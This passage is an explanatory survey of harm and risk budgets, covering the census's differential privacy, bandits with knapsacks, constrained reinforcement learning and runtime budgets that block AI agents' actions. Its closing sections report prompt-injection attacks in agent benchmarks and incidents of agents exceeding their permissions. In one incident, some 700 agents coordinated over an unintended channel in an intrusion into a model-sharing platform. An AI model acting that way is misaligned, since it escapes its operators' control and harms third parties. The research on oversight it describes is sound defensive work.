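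The bureau then divided the budget among levels of geography. In the data about people, the nation received 2.5%, states about 35%, counties 11%, census tracts 17%, specially drawn groups of blocks 31%, and individual blocks 4%. Strictly, these are shares of a related measure of privacy loss that suits the type of noise the bureau used. Because individual blocks received so little, their counts are the noisiest, and some researchers argued that this made the data less useful for studying small areas.

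The bureau published each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block without adding noise, so the budget of ε = 19.61 doesn't cover what those figures reveal. Later tables from the same census had their own allocations.

Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 lets a person's record make some result more than 300 million times as likely, which is hardly a guarantee. This is the worst case, for somebody who combines all the tables, and the privacy loss from any one table is much smaller. But an ε of 19.61 is still much larger than the values of around 1 or less that researchers often recommend.

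### Budgets that refill every day

Apple collects some statistics from users' devices and adds noise before the data leave the device. Jun Tang and colleagues examined the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on macOS 10.12* (2017). The privacy loss for each piece of data was 1 or 2, but a computer could send several a day, for a daily total of up to 16 across four features. The budget reset every day, so by basic composition the possible loss after 30 days was 480.

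Apple disputed this way of adding up the losses, saying it did not link different kinds of data from the same person or build profiles over time. That reduces the danger if Apple keeps its word, but differential privacy on the device is supposed to protect people even if they don't trust the company that receives the data.

A daily refill is harder to justify here than in a nuclear plant. Once mechanics have repaired a pump, the danger from last week's outage has passed. With a daily refill, the plant loses track of how much risk it has taken, but its current risk has returned to the baseline. Collected data can still reveal things years later, especially when combined with newer data. A downloadable AI model is more like the data than the pump, because its developer can't recall the copies.

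Google avoided part of the problem in RAPPOR, a system it described in 2014 for collecting statistics from its Chrome browser. The browser creates a noisy version of an answer once and bases all later reports on it. As long as the true answer stays the same, averaging repeated reports can't remove that first layer of noise, so the total privacy loss is limited however long the collection continues.

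### A proof and an estimate

The Census Bureau can prove a limit on privacy loss because it adds the random noise itself and knows the noise's exact distribution. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, have to use past failures to estimate how often pumps will fail, and the estimate may be too high or too low. The real privacy loss is often smaller than the Bureau's limit and can exceed it only if the software departs from the mathematics. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this can happen, because the way computers round numbers could let an attacker recover the data that the noise was meant to protect in some systems.

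The proof covers only privacy loss, which isn't the same as harm. The measured loss is the same whether the data concern shoe sizes or HIV status. It also excludes anything a study would have revealed about a person without their data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part. If two companies publish statistics about the same people, the privacy losses add up, but usually nobody tracks the total.

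ICDP is closer to a harm that people care about, but it covers only damage to the core. It doesn't depend on whether the plant is near a city or in a desert, or on whether the radioactive material stays inside the building. A companion measure, the probability of a large early release of radiation, partly fills this gap. Its limits in the NRC template are ten times lower than those for ICDP.

The two methods also treat attackers differently. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may already know everything about everyone else in the dataset. Plant risk models generally exclude sabotage, because failure records can't predict what a determined person will do. A developer that wanted to count misuse of an AI model against a harm budget would have to account for attackers without a mathematical proof like the one behind differential privacy.

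## How to spend a limited budget while still learning: bandits with knapsacks

Nuclear plants have decades of failure records, so engineers can estimate how much of the risk budget a repair will use before mechanics start work. A company that deploys a new kind of system may have no such records. It then has to try each option to find out how much harm it causes, and every trial uses some of the harm budget. Computer scientists call this kind of problem "bandits with knapsacks".

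The name comes from two older problems. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has a fixed number of plays on several slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine provides information but may earn less than playing the best one found so far. Researchers judge a strategy by its regret, the difference between its expected winnings and those of a gambler who knew the average payouts from the start. In the knapsack problem, a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

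*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) combined the two. An algorithm has m options, or arms, and a known number of rounds, T. In each round it picks one arm, then observes the reward and how much of each limited resource the arm used. These amounts all lie between 0 and 1, and each arm's amounts follow a fixed but unknown probability distribution.

Each resource has a hard budget. The process ends as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget, and the reward from that last round doesn't count. Time is one of the resources, so the process also ends after T rounds. The algorithm can choose the null arm, which earns nothing and uses only time. Badanidiyuru and colleagues were thinking of resources such as a shop's stock or an advertiser's money, but harm can also be a resource if doing nothing causes no harm.

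### A worked example

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to process 10,000 batches of payments, and its harm budget is 100 misdirected payments. Arm A is full automation. It earns 1 unit of reward per batch and misdirects one payment in 2% of batches, so its average charge is 0.02 per batch. Arm B adds human checks, which cost money, so it earns only 0.4 per batch, but its average charge is 0.002. For now, assume the bank knows these figures.

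| Policy | Batches processed | Average harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| B only | 10,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| A for 44% of batches, B for the rest | 10,000 | 100 | 6,667 |

With A alone, the bank runs out of harm budget halfway through. With B alone, it finishes with 80 units of the budget left. The mixture uses all the time and all the budget, and earns a third more than A alone.

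To find the best mixture, the bank solves a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. If p is the share of batches that each arm processes, the problem is:

maximise 1 × p_A + 0.4 × p_B

subject to 0.02 × p_A + 0.002 × p_B ≤ 0.01 and p_A + p_B ≤ 1

The 0.01 is the budget divided by the number of batches. If p_A and p_B add up to less than 1, the null arm is used for the rest. Here both limits are met exactly, so p_A = 0.008 ÷ 0.018, or 44%. The average reward is two-thirds of a unit per batch, or 6,667 units in total.

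Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a higher expected reward than the linear program's solution, even if it knows every distribution in advance and adjusts its choices as it goes. In the program, harm arrives at exactly its average rate. In practice the number of misdirected payments would typically vary by about 10 either way, so a bank that kept to the 44% mixture would run out of budget early about half the time.

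### The shadow price

The shadow price of a budget is the extra benefit that one more unit of it would allow. If the bank were allowed 101 misdirected payments instead of 100, it could move about 56 batches from B to A. Each would earn 0.6 more units of reward, so the shadow price is about 33 units of reward per misdirected payment.

The shadow price depends on the size of the budget. With a budget of fewer than 20 misdirected payments, the bank couldn't process every batch, even using human checks. Another unit of budget would let it process 500 more batches with human checks, so the shadow price would be 200. With a budget of more than 200, the bank could automate everything, so the shadow price would be zero.

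In the theory, the budget is fixed and only reward counts, so the 80 units left over with B alone are a waste. But if each misdirected payment does damage equal to 50 units of reward, the mixture has a net value of 6,667 − 5,000 = 1,667, while B alone has a net value of 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000. The bank would do better with a smaller budget whenever the damage from a unit of harm exceeds the shadow price. The shadow price can therefore help in setting the size of a budget, but it doesn't determine whether anyone should use up an allowance of harm just because it is available.

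### Learning while spending

In the real problem the bank doesn't know the rewards or the harm rates. One of the algorithms in *Bandits with Knapsacks* deals with this by keeping a price for each resource and choosing the arm that offers the best value for money. It works as follows:

1. Try each arm once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
2. Estimate each arm's average reward on the high side and its resource use on the low side, with wider margins for arms that have had fewer trials.
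3. Multiply each arm's estimated use of each resource by the current price, and add up the results to get the arm's cost.
4. Choose the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to cost.
5. Raise the price of each resource that the chosen arm uses, by the formula new price = old price × (1 + ε)^(estimated use).
6. Return to step 2, and stop when a budget runs out.

The step size ε is √(ln d ÷ B), where d is the number of resources and B is the budget each resource has after rescaling the units to make the budgets equal. The bank's two resources are time and harm. If both have a budget of 100, each batch uses 0.01 units of time.

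Once the estimates are accurate, A is the better choice when the algorithm gives more weight to time, and B is better when it gives more weight to harm. A uses harm twice as fast as time, so processing batches with A increases the weight on harm until B becomes the better choice. B uses time five times as fast as harm, so using B shifts the weight back toward time. The algorithm keeps switching between the two and ends up using A for about 44% of batches, without solving the linear program.

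The algorithm tries unfamiliar arms because it starts with high estimates of their reward and low estimates of their resource use. This is a questionable default for safety, because the algorithm treats an untested arm as almost harmless until it has evidence otherwise. The hard budget limits the damage however wrong the estimates are, because the algorithm counts the harm it observes and can exceed the budget by at most the harm counted in one round.

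### What the regret bound means

Let OPT be the expected reward of the best possible policy for somebody who knows all the distributions. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that:

regret ≤ Õ(√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m ÷ B))

The Õ means the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors. The term √(m × OPT) is the reward usually lost while learning in a bandit problem without a budget. The budget adds the term OPT × √(m ÷ B), because a bad choice uses up resources that the algorithm could have spent on better choices later.

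For the bank, m is 2, B is 100 and OPT is at most 6,667. The two terms come to about 115 and 943, which together are 16% of the best reward. The actual guarantee is weaker because of the missing factors, but the formula shows how regret changes with scale. With 100 times as many batches and 100 times the budget, regret would be only ten times as large, or 1.6% of the best reward. With a budget of 2, the second term alone would equal OPT, so the guarantee would hold even if the algorithm earned nothing.

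Badanidiyuru and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid regret of this size on every problem. For any number of arms, budget and OPT, each algorithm has some problem, which can differ from one algorithm to another, on which its regret is at least this large (or as large as OPT, if that is smaller), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The simplest way to learn is to test all the arms equally for a while and then settle on the best mixture. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins, includes a problem that shows how this can fail when the budget is small. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and a budget of 50 units of harm. A bad arm earns nothing and causes 1 unit of harm every time it is tried. A good arm and a decoy both earn 1 per trial, but the good arm causes a unit of harm once in 200 trials on average and the decoy once in 100. After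 50 trials of each arm, the bad arm has used the entire budget, and each of the other two has probably caused no harm. An adaptive algorithm would abandon the bad arm after a few trials.

Some algorithms hold part of the budget in reserve so that bad luck doesn't end the process early. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) studies one that solves the linear program again each round, using optimistic estimates and a slightly reduced budget. For the bank's 10,000 batches, the paper's formula gives a reserve several times larger than the whole budget. With a million batches and a budget of 10,000, the reserve would be about 40% of the budget. Constants in proofs tend to be larger than necessary, so a working system could probably reserve less, but the guarantee is clearly meant for budgets that cover thousands of small harms.

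### Limits on early spending

The basic model limits only total harm, so the bank could use A for the first 4,444 batches, cause 89 of its 100 units of harm, and then use B for the rest. It would earn the same 6,667, but the customers in the first half would bear most of the harm, and little budget would remain if something went wrong later.

Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, require the total to stay on schedule throughout:

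total charges after t rounds ≤ c × t, for every t

Here c is the permitted average per round. For the bank it is 0.01, so the AI system could misdirect no more than 10 payments in the first 1,000 batches. In error-budget terms, the average burn rate since the start could never exceed 1. The bank could still save unused allowance for later.

An algorithm can obey this limit by skipping any round in which the largest possible charge would break it. The bank's largest charge is 1, so the bank would have to skip 99 batches before processing the first. After each misdirected payment, it might have to wait for enough allowance to build up again.

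Elumar and colleagues propose an algorithm that aims slightly below the permitted average to build up a reserve, so it has to skip fewer rounds. In simulations of 500,000 rounds with three arms and a permitted average of 0.5, it skipped far fewer rounds and earned more than an ordinary knapsack algorithm with the skipping rule added.

Their regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it also depends on how close each arm's average charge is to c. For the bank, the smallest gap is 0.008, between B's 0.002 and the permitted 0.01. The bound includes the inverse cube of that gap, which is nearly two million, so it guarantees nothing about regret over 10,000 batches. The limit on harm still holds because it depends on the skipping rule, not the estimates.

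### Budgets that refill

*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) allows negative charges, which restore the budget, as when a shop receives new stock. Whenever less than 1 unit of any resource remains, the algorithm chooses a "void action" that uses none of it and may restore some. No single charge can exceed 1, so the budget never falls below zero. If the distributions of rewards and charges stay the same, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

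The anytime limit is a special case. Elumar and colleagues explain that it works like a budget that starts empty and gains c every round.

Whether a harm budget should refill depends on the harm. The bank might reasonably restore a unit when it recovers a misdirected payment, but it can't undo the eviction of a customer whose rent never arrived. In the mathematics, subtracting a unit and later adding it back leaves the budget as if no harm had occurred.

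### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, a choice in one round doesn't affect the options in the next, but an AI agent that deletes a file or obtains a password changes its later options. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards, can handle such cases. Its counterpart to the knapsack model is the constrained Markov decision process. In this model, an agent moves between states, and each action brings a reward and a cost. The agent tries to maximize its total reward while keeping its total cost under a cap.

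Many versions discount later use of the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm 100 steps from now uses 37% as much of the budget as the same harm now. Discounting may suit money, but there is no obvious reason to count an injury for less because it happens later.

#### Caps on the average and caps on every run

The cap usually applies to the average harm over many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this standard definition and notes that it doesn't guarantee that each run stays under the cap. For example, an agent that causes 100 units of harm in each of 5 runs and none in the other 95 still meets an average cap of 5 units.

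Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that some tasks, such as landing a plane, need a cap on cost in every run, because succeeding 99% of the time may not be enough. Their method includes the remaining budget in the agent's state. Each cost reduces the budget, and if the budget falls below zero, the agent incurs a very large penalty. The agent can therefore learn to take more risk when plenty of budget remains and less when it is nearly gone. Sootla and colleagues also varied the starting budget during training, which let them train one agent to work with many budgets.

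In theory, an infinite penalty for overspending rules out any policy that could exceed the budget. In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate. It also applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not have found yet. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the starting budget as an agent trains can reduce its violations during training.

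*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the idea to language models. Its method tracks the remaining budget while a model generates text and uses a separately trained critic to guide the output, so the model needs no retraining.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that computing even an approximately optimal policy under a strict cap is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. It offers a faster method that may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount, provided no single cost is too large.

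#### Caps on probability

A cap on average cost can also limit the chance of any harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, does this by giving the agent a small credit for every safe step. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state must not exceed 1%. Each safe step lowers the run's total cost by 0.00001, each unsafe step raises it by 0.99999, and the average total across runs must not be above zero. The expected number of unsafe steps per run is then at most 0.01, so the chance of having one or more can't exceed 1%. The method can be stricter than necessary. If unsafe steps tend to come in groups of ten, for instance, it limits the chance of an unsafe run to about 0.1%.

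#### Overspending while learning

Some guarantees allow the agent to exceed its cap while it learns. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study tasks that continue indefinitely, with a limit on the average cost per step. Their algorithm keeps a running total of its violations and penalises new ones more heavily as that total rises, up to a fixed maximum. Over T steps, the total excess is at most on the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which would be about 1,000 units after a million steps and 10,000 after 100 million. The average excess per step shrinks towards zero, which satisfies the limit, but the number of people harmed beyond the limit could keep growing.

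### How real harm breaks the assumptions

The knapsack guarantees assume that the charge in each round has a known maximum, that the algorithm receives this charge immediately, and that each arm's distribution never changes. Harm from AI may break all three assumptions.

#### Very large harms

If a fault could misdirect up to 50 payments in one batch, the bank would have to rescale its units so that 50 payments count as 1. Its budget of 100 payments would then become a budget of 2, for which the regret bound guarantees nothing. To be sure of staying within budget, the bank would also have to stop as soon as its remaining budget fell below 50 payments.

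The theory still works if the largest possible charge for one action is known and the budget is many times larger. If that maximum is unknown, one action could exceed any budget, and only the null arm is certain to stay within it. The method in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and the algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues also need an upper limit on the charge.

#### Late or hidden harms

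Suppose customers report each misdirected payment only after the bank has processed another 1,000 batches. If the bank has been using A, customers will report about 20 more misdirected payments after the count reaches 100. The bank could hold back 20 units for this expected number. It couldn't hold back enough for the worst case, which is 1,000 payments, ten times the whole budget.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Censored Consumption of Resources* (2020) describes a separate line of research on bandits with delayed feedback, in which rewards arrive in a later round. The knapsack guarantees above don't cover harm that is recorded late, because both the stopping rule and the skipping rule depend on an up-to-date total.

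Harms that nobody reports are worse, because the algorithm will favour arms whose harm goes unnoticed. If customers notice only half of the misdirected payments, A appears to have an average charge of 0.01. The bank can then automate every batch and record exactly 100 misdirected payments, when the real number is 200.

The bank could avoid both delay and unbounded deductions by subtracting the estimated harm of each automated batch, say 0.02, before processing it. The budget would then limit only estimated harm, and the algorithm would not correct an estimate that was too low.

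#### Changing conditions

An AI system's harm rate can change when its developer updates it or when criminals find a new way to misuse it. In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) studied the extreme case, in which an adversary decides each round what reward each action earns and how much of the budget it uses. They proved that an algorithm can guarantee only a fraction of the reward from the best fixed mixture of actions. In the worst case, that fraction is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

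The difficulty is deciding how much budget to save. In an example from Slivkins's textbook, one arm does nothing and the other uses 1 unit of budget per round, with enough budget for half the rounds. The active arm earns 0.5 per round in the first half and either 1 or nothing per round in the second, and the outcome can't be predicted. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000. The safest plan is to spend 80% of the budget in the first half. If the second half is worthless, this plan earns 2,000, while the best fixed mixture of the two arms would have earned 2,500. If the second half is good, it earns 3,000 instead of 3,750. Either way the plan earns 80% of what the best fixed mixture would have earned, and no other plan can guarantee a higher percentage.

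Guarantees can be much weaker when the budget is small compared with the number of rounds. The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues guarantees a fixed fraction of what the best single strategy would earn without a budget limit, minus a regret term. For the bank, with 0.01 units per batch and no refills, that fraction is 1%. If every skipped batch restored 0.1 units, the fraction would be 10%.

Most real conditions fall between perfectly stable and fully adversarial. *Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2023) gives guarantees that weaken gradually as rewards and budget use vary more from round to round.

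In the textbook's version of the problem, the adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round. Someone trying to bypass a model's safeguards can instead watch how the model responds and change tactics. The hard limit on total harm still holds against such an attacker, as long as the amount deducted from the budget each round is bounded and is available to the algorithm immediately. But the attacker could use up the budget to force the system to stop.

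## Risk budgets for AI agents at runtime

An AI agent with access to a company's accounts can place an order, issue a refund or delete a database without waiting for anyone. Most controls on such agents check one action at a time. In 2026 researchers proposed adding a budget, managed by software outside the agent. The software estimates how much harm an action could do, subtracts that amount from an allowance, and blocks the action if too little is left. As with the maintenance budgets of nuclear plants, the deductions are based on risk. Constrained reinforcement learning changes an agent through training, whereas these budgets apply while the agent is running, so a company can use them with a model that somebody else trained.

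### The irreversibility budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing department run by fifty agents, each buying for one product line. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company will tolerate $250,000 at risk over a trading day. Normally the agents buy at different times and stay well within that figure. Then a supplier's prices jump, and all fifty receive the same alert and decide to buy at once. Each order is within its agent's limit, but together the orders put far more than $250,000 at risk.

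#### The charge for one action

The irreversibility budget counts each action's residual loss, which is what the company still loses after cancelling, recovering or claiming back whatever it can. A draft order has almost no residual loss, while a signed long-term contract may have a lot. A cap on the total value of orders would treat the two alike.

Nobody knows the residual loss in advance, so the software takes a probability distribution and charges a high quantile of it. In the example, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average and loses the other 25%. Recovery varies, but in 95% of cases the loss is no more than 52%, so:

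charge = 0.52 × value of the order

A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the company loses only $3,750 on average. A budget of $250,000 allows 32 such orders.

Quantiles work badly for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so the action uses none of the budget. Two such actions, if independent, have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss. The 95th percentile for the pair is therefore $1 million, even though their separate charges add up to zero. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this measure, value-at-risk, has this flaw and that expected shortfall does not. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, so the charge for one action would be $800,000.

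#### Reserving before acting

The software keeps three ledgers: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to, and one for the tenant, the organisation that owns the whole fleet. When an agent proposes an action, the software goes through these steps:

1. Look up the charge in a specification that the agent cannot change.
2. Check that all three ledgers have room for it, after counting both completed actions and outstanding reservations.
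3. Block the action if any ledger lacks room. Otherwise, reserve the charge in all three at once.
4. Confirm the charge when the action goes through, or cancel the reservation if it doesn't.

The software reserves part of the budget before an agent acts, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's credit card. Without reservations, two agents could each read a balance of $10,000 and both spend it. If the software can't tell which type an action is, it applies the highest charge among the types that match.

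A human approver can still let a blocked order through. The software then records that order against a separate allowance, so the approval doesn't enlarge the ordinary budget.

### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their budget in a simulation, without real agents, suppliers or money. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In calm periods, the fifty agents together propose about one order every 40 steps. The price alert raises this rate a hundredfold, to about 2.5 orders per step, for 50 steps.

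With per-action limits alone, the fleet exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs, and exposure averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the budget, no run exceeded the tolerance, and exposure averaged $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance. The ratio is 0.48 because, when the budget is full, the company has reserved 52% of the value of its orders but loses only 25% on average, and 25 ÷ 52 is 0.48.

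Per-action limits were enough for ten agents, but exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times, or $12 million, with a thousand. The budget kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance regardless of the number of agents. Under per-action limits, the ratio rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents because the simulation fixed the tolerance at $250,000. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate more exposure, so the ratio of 48 partly reflects the fixed tolerance.

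Dividing the tolerance equally among the fifty agents would not solve the problem, because each would get $5,000, less than the charge for one typical order. A shared budget lets a few agents buy on a quiet day and stops the rest when all fifty try to buy at once.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were observed immediately, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker, because the rush was over by the time its losses appeared. An error budget would have the same weakness here.

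The budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during the rush, so it may have blocked some good purchases. Once the budget ran out, routine orders also had to wait for the next window. Letting an approver authorise up to 50 more actions per window brought activity after the rush back to 93% and added $75,000 of approved exposure. When one workflow used most of the shared budget, another completed only 48% of its normal work. Separate ledgers that capped each workflow at 60% of the total raised this to 89%.

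#### When the charges are wrong

These results assume that the charges are correct and the budget equals the tolerance. The table shows how often exposure exceeded $250,000 when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler changed one of these assumptions.

| Condition | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges half as large as they should be | 32% |
| Budget twice the tolerance | 33% |
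| Alert also reduces how much the company recovers | 59% |
| Same, but charges rise 5 ticks into the rush | 39% |

Halving the charge lowers it from 52% of an order's value to 26%. That is barely above the average loss of 25%, so ordinary bad luck can push the fleet over its budget. Doubling the budget instead has nearly the same effect.

Overcharging is safer than undercharging but can halt work. With charges four times too high, agents completed only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the high side because a manager would notice stalled purchases quickly, but would not notice that charges were too low until losses occurred.

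#### Correlated losses

The 59% result comes from charges that would have been right on an ordinary day. In this test, the price alert made the agents buy together and cut average recovery from 75% to 25%. Recovery could fall like this if fifty buyers tried to cancel with the same supplier. The average loss rose to 75% of an order's value, while the charge stayed at 52%.

The software could raise its charges when it detected a rush, but this helped only if it happened almost immediately. A ten-tick delay was no better than never detecting the rush, because at 2.5 orders a tick even a full budget would last only about 13 ticks, so most of it was gone before the new charges applied.

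To see whether real agents act together in this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, independent agents given the same task tended to take the same external actions, such as making a refund. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. The runs support the assumption that a shared trigger leads to simultaneous actions, but they come from test environments, so they can't show how much money a company would recover afterwards.

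#### Declared charges and real losses

The irreversibility budget limits declared charges firmly but real losses much more weakly. The limit on charges holds if the software identifies each agent correctly, keeps one consistent balance and never counts a confirmation twice. The limit on real losses also requires charges that are high enough, including when many losses have the same cause. In the runs where real losses exceeded the budget because recovery fell, the ledger still showed a total within $250,000.

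The right charge was easier to set in the simulation than it would be in practice, because the designers knew the distribution of losses and could calculate the charge from it. A company would have to estimate that distribution from its own records, and may have few records of its worst losses. Reserving and confirming a charge took only 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer, although a working system would also have to save each entry and coordinate between machines.

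Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, tested a simpler budget with real language models, shared across the steps of one agent's workflow. Before each step, the software samples several possible outcomes, scores how dangerous each would be, and averages the worst ones, with the most weight on the very worst. The agent can proceed only if this average fits within the remaining budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. With Meta's Llama 3 70B model, the success rate of attacks through the user's own instructions fell from 88% to 44%. For attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, it fell from 46% to 14%. These are large improvements, but a 44% success rate is still too high for the agent to be safe, and a budget can't stop a harmful step that the scoring rates as harmless.

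### A budget of tolls

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, takes an approach from insurance. Each action that affects the outside world has a price, called a toll, which depends on how much riskier it is than a safe default. The contract fixes the default in advance. For paying an invoice, it might be drafting the payment for someone to approve, and for sending an email, saving a draft. The toll is:

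toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

Here ρ (rho) turns an uncertain loss L into a single figure that gives extra weight to large losses. Chen's main example is:

ρ(L) = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(average of e^(γL))

A larger γ (gamma) gives large losses more weight. Suppose paying an invoice directly has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, while the default, drafting it for approval, has a 0.1% chance. The expected losses differ by $90, but with a γ of 0.0001 per dollar, the toll is about $153. If an action is safer than its default, the toll is zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by being careful.

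#### The theorem

Calculating each action's exact toll would take too long, so the software uses an upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the software allows the action and subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person.

Chen's theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every upper estimate is at least as large as the true toll. It then follows that, with the same probability:

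sum of the true tolls of all completed actions ≤ starting budget

The software never subtracts more than remains in the budget, so the upper estimates of harm can't add up to more than the starting budget. If the actual harm in every case is at or below its estimate, the total actual harm can't exceed the starting budget either.

For example, with a budget of $1,000 and an upper estimate of $200 for each invoice's toll, the agent can pay five invoices directly. Their true tolls total about $765. But any one of those payments could still lose $10,000, because a toll measures risk and the theorem doesn't cap the actual loss. The theorem also leaves out any risk from the safe default, such as a supplier stopping deliveries while a payment waits for approval.

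The hard part is producing upper estimates that are high enough. Standard statistical methods can do this if future actions resemble the ones used for calibration. An agent that changes its plans after a refusal may break that condition, so Chen says live systems need methods that adapt as they run.

#### Why behaviour may not improve

Chen explains that an agent with a toll budget does not necessarily cause less harm than one without, and describes the theorem as "a reserve accounting guarantee, not a welfare theorem". The agent's rewards may favour dangerous outcomes, so discouraging one action can push it towards something worse. There may also be no safer way to do the job, in which case the agent gets less done. Even if a toll makes the agent more cautious at each step, the whole sequence of steps may not be safer.

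Experiments are therefore needed to show whether tolls help. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applied them to database changes, customer refunds, and recorded tasks from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. The budget needed to let agents carry out half of their consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, so a company couldn't simply copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

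Chen also had three language models propose changes to a working database. When the budget was low, the system prevented losses with all three models. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a low budget blocks most risky actions, including useful ones. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal, so the same task may need a larger budget with one model than with another.

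### Limiting the number of steps

A simpler budget limits how many steps an agent can take. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) calculates such a limit from the chance of loss of control, meaning that one of the agent's actions has an effect its operator did not permit.

At each step the agent may lose control, finish the task, stop safely or be shut down by a monitor. Otherwise it continues. For a run that has reached a given step, let e be the chance that the agent loses control at that step, and h the chance that the run ends there for any reason, including loss of control. For now, both are the same at every step.

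To lose control at step k, the agent must first get through k − 1 steps without the run ending, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(k−1). The chance of losing control at exactly that step is therefore e × (1 − h)^(k−1). Adding this up for steps 1 to K gives:

chance of losing control within K steps = (e ÷ h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

If the operator will tolerate a chance of at most ε, the largest permitted K is:

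K = ln(1 − εh ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose h is 0.01, e is 0.001 and the tolerance ε is 2%. Then εh ÷ e is 0.2, and ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.99) is about 22.2, so the limit is 22 steps. The chance of losing control is 1.98% after 22 steps and 2.06% after 23.

That chance never exceeds e ÷ h, here 10%, however long the run, because most runs end in some other way. If the agent became more likely to finish or stop safely, so that h rose to 0.05 while e stayed the same, the chance could never exceed 2% and the operator would need no step limit. Halving e instead would raise the limit from 22 steps to 50. The operator could halve e by making the agent half as likely to attempt something forbidden, or by making such attempts half as likely to succeed.

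#### Several agents

A step limit that is safe for one agent may be far too high for a fleet. If fifty agents run independently under the 22-step limit, the chance that at least one loses control is about 63%. Even if each agent took only one step, the chance would be 4.9%, so no step limit could keep the fleet's risk within 2%.

If the agents are not independent, the figure for 22 steps could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. It would be 2% if the agents all lose control together or not at all, and 99% if no two ever lose control in the same run of the fleet. The low figure isn't necessarily reassuring, since any loss of control would then involve all fifty agents at once.

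Recent incidents give reason to doubt independence. Bouke reviewed 22 reports of agents exceeding their permissions. Seven involved several agents, which in every case communicated through a channel nobody had intended them to use. In the largest, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 agents shared a channel and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

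#### Where the numbers would come from

The 0.01 and 0.001 above are illustrative. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found none that published everything needed to estimate the chances for each step. Only 26 released any step-by-step records, and 79 didn't separate runs that reached their limit from runs that failed.

The chances may also change during a run. An agent could become more likely to try something forbidden after several failures, or behave differently when its input shows that few steps remain. The formula then no longer applies, and estimates made with one step limit may be wrong for another.

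Agents also have to be able to stop safely in practice. In one incident in Bouke's review, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times.

### Dividing a budget within one system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. It monitors the system's behavior, estimates how much risk comes from each part, and can restrict the part that seems responsible. The basic condition is that the total risk from all three parts stays within their total budget.

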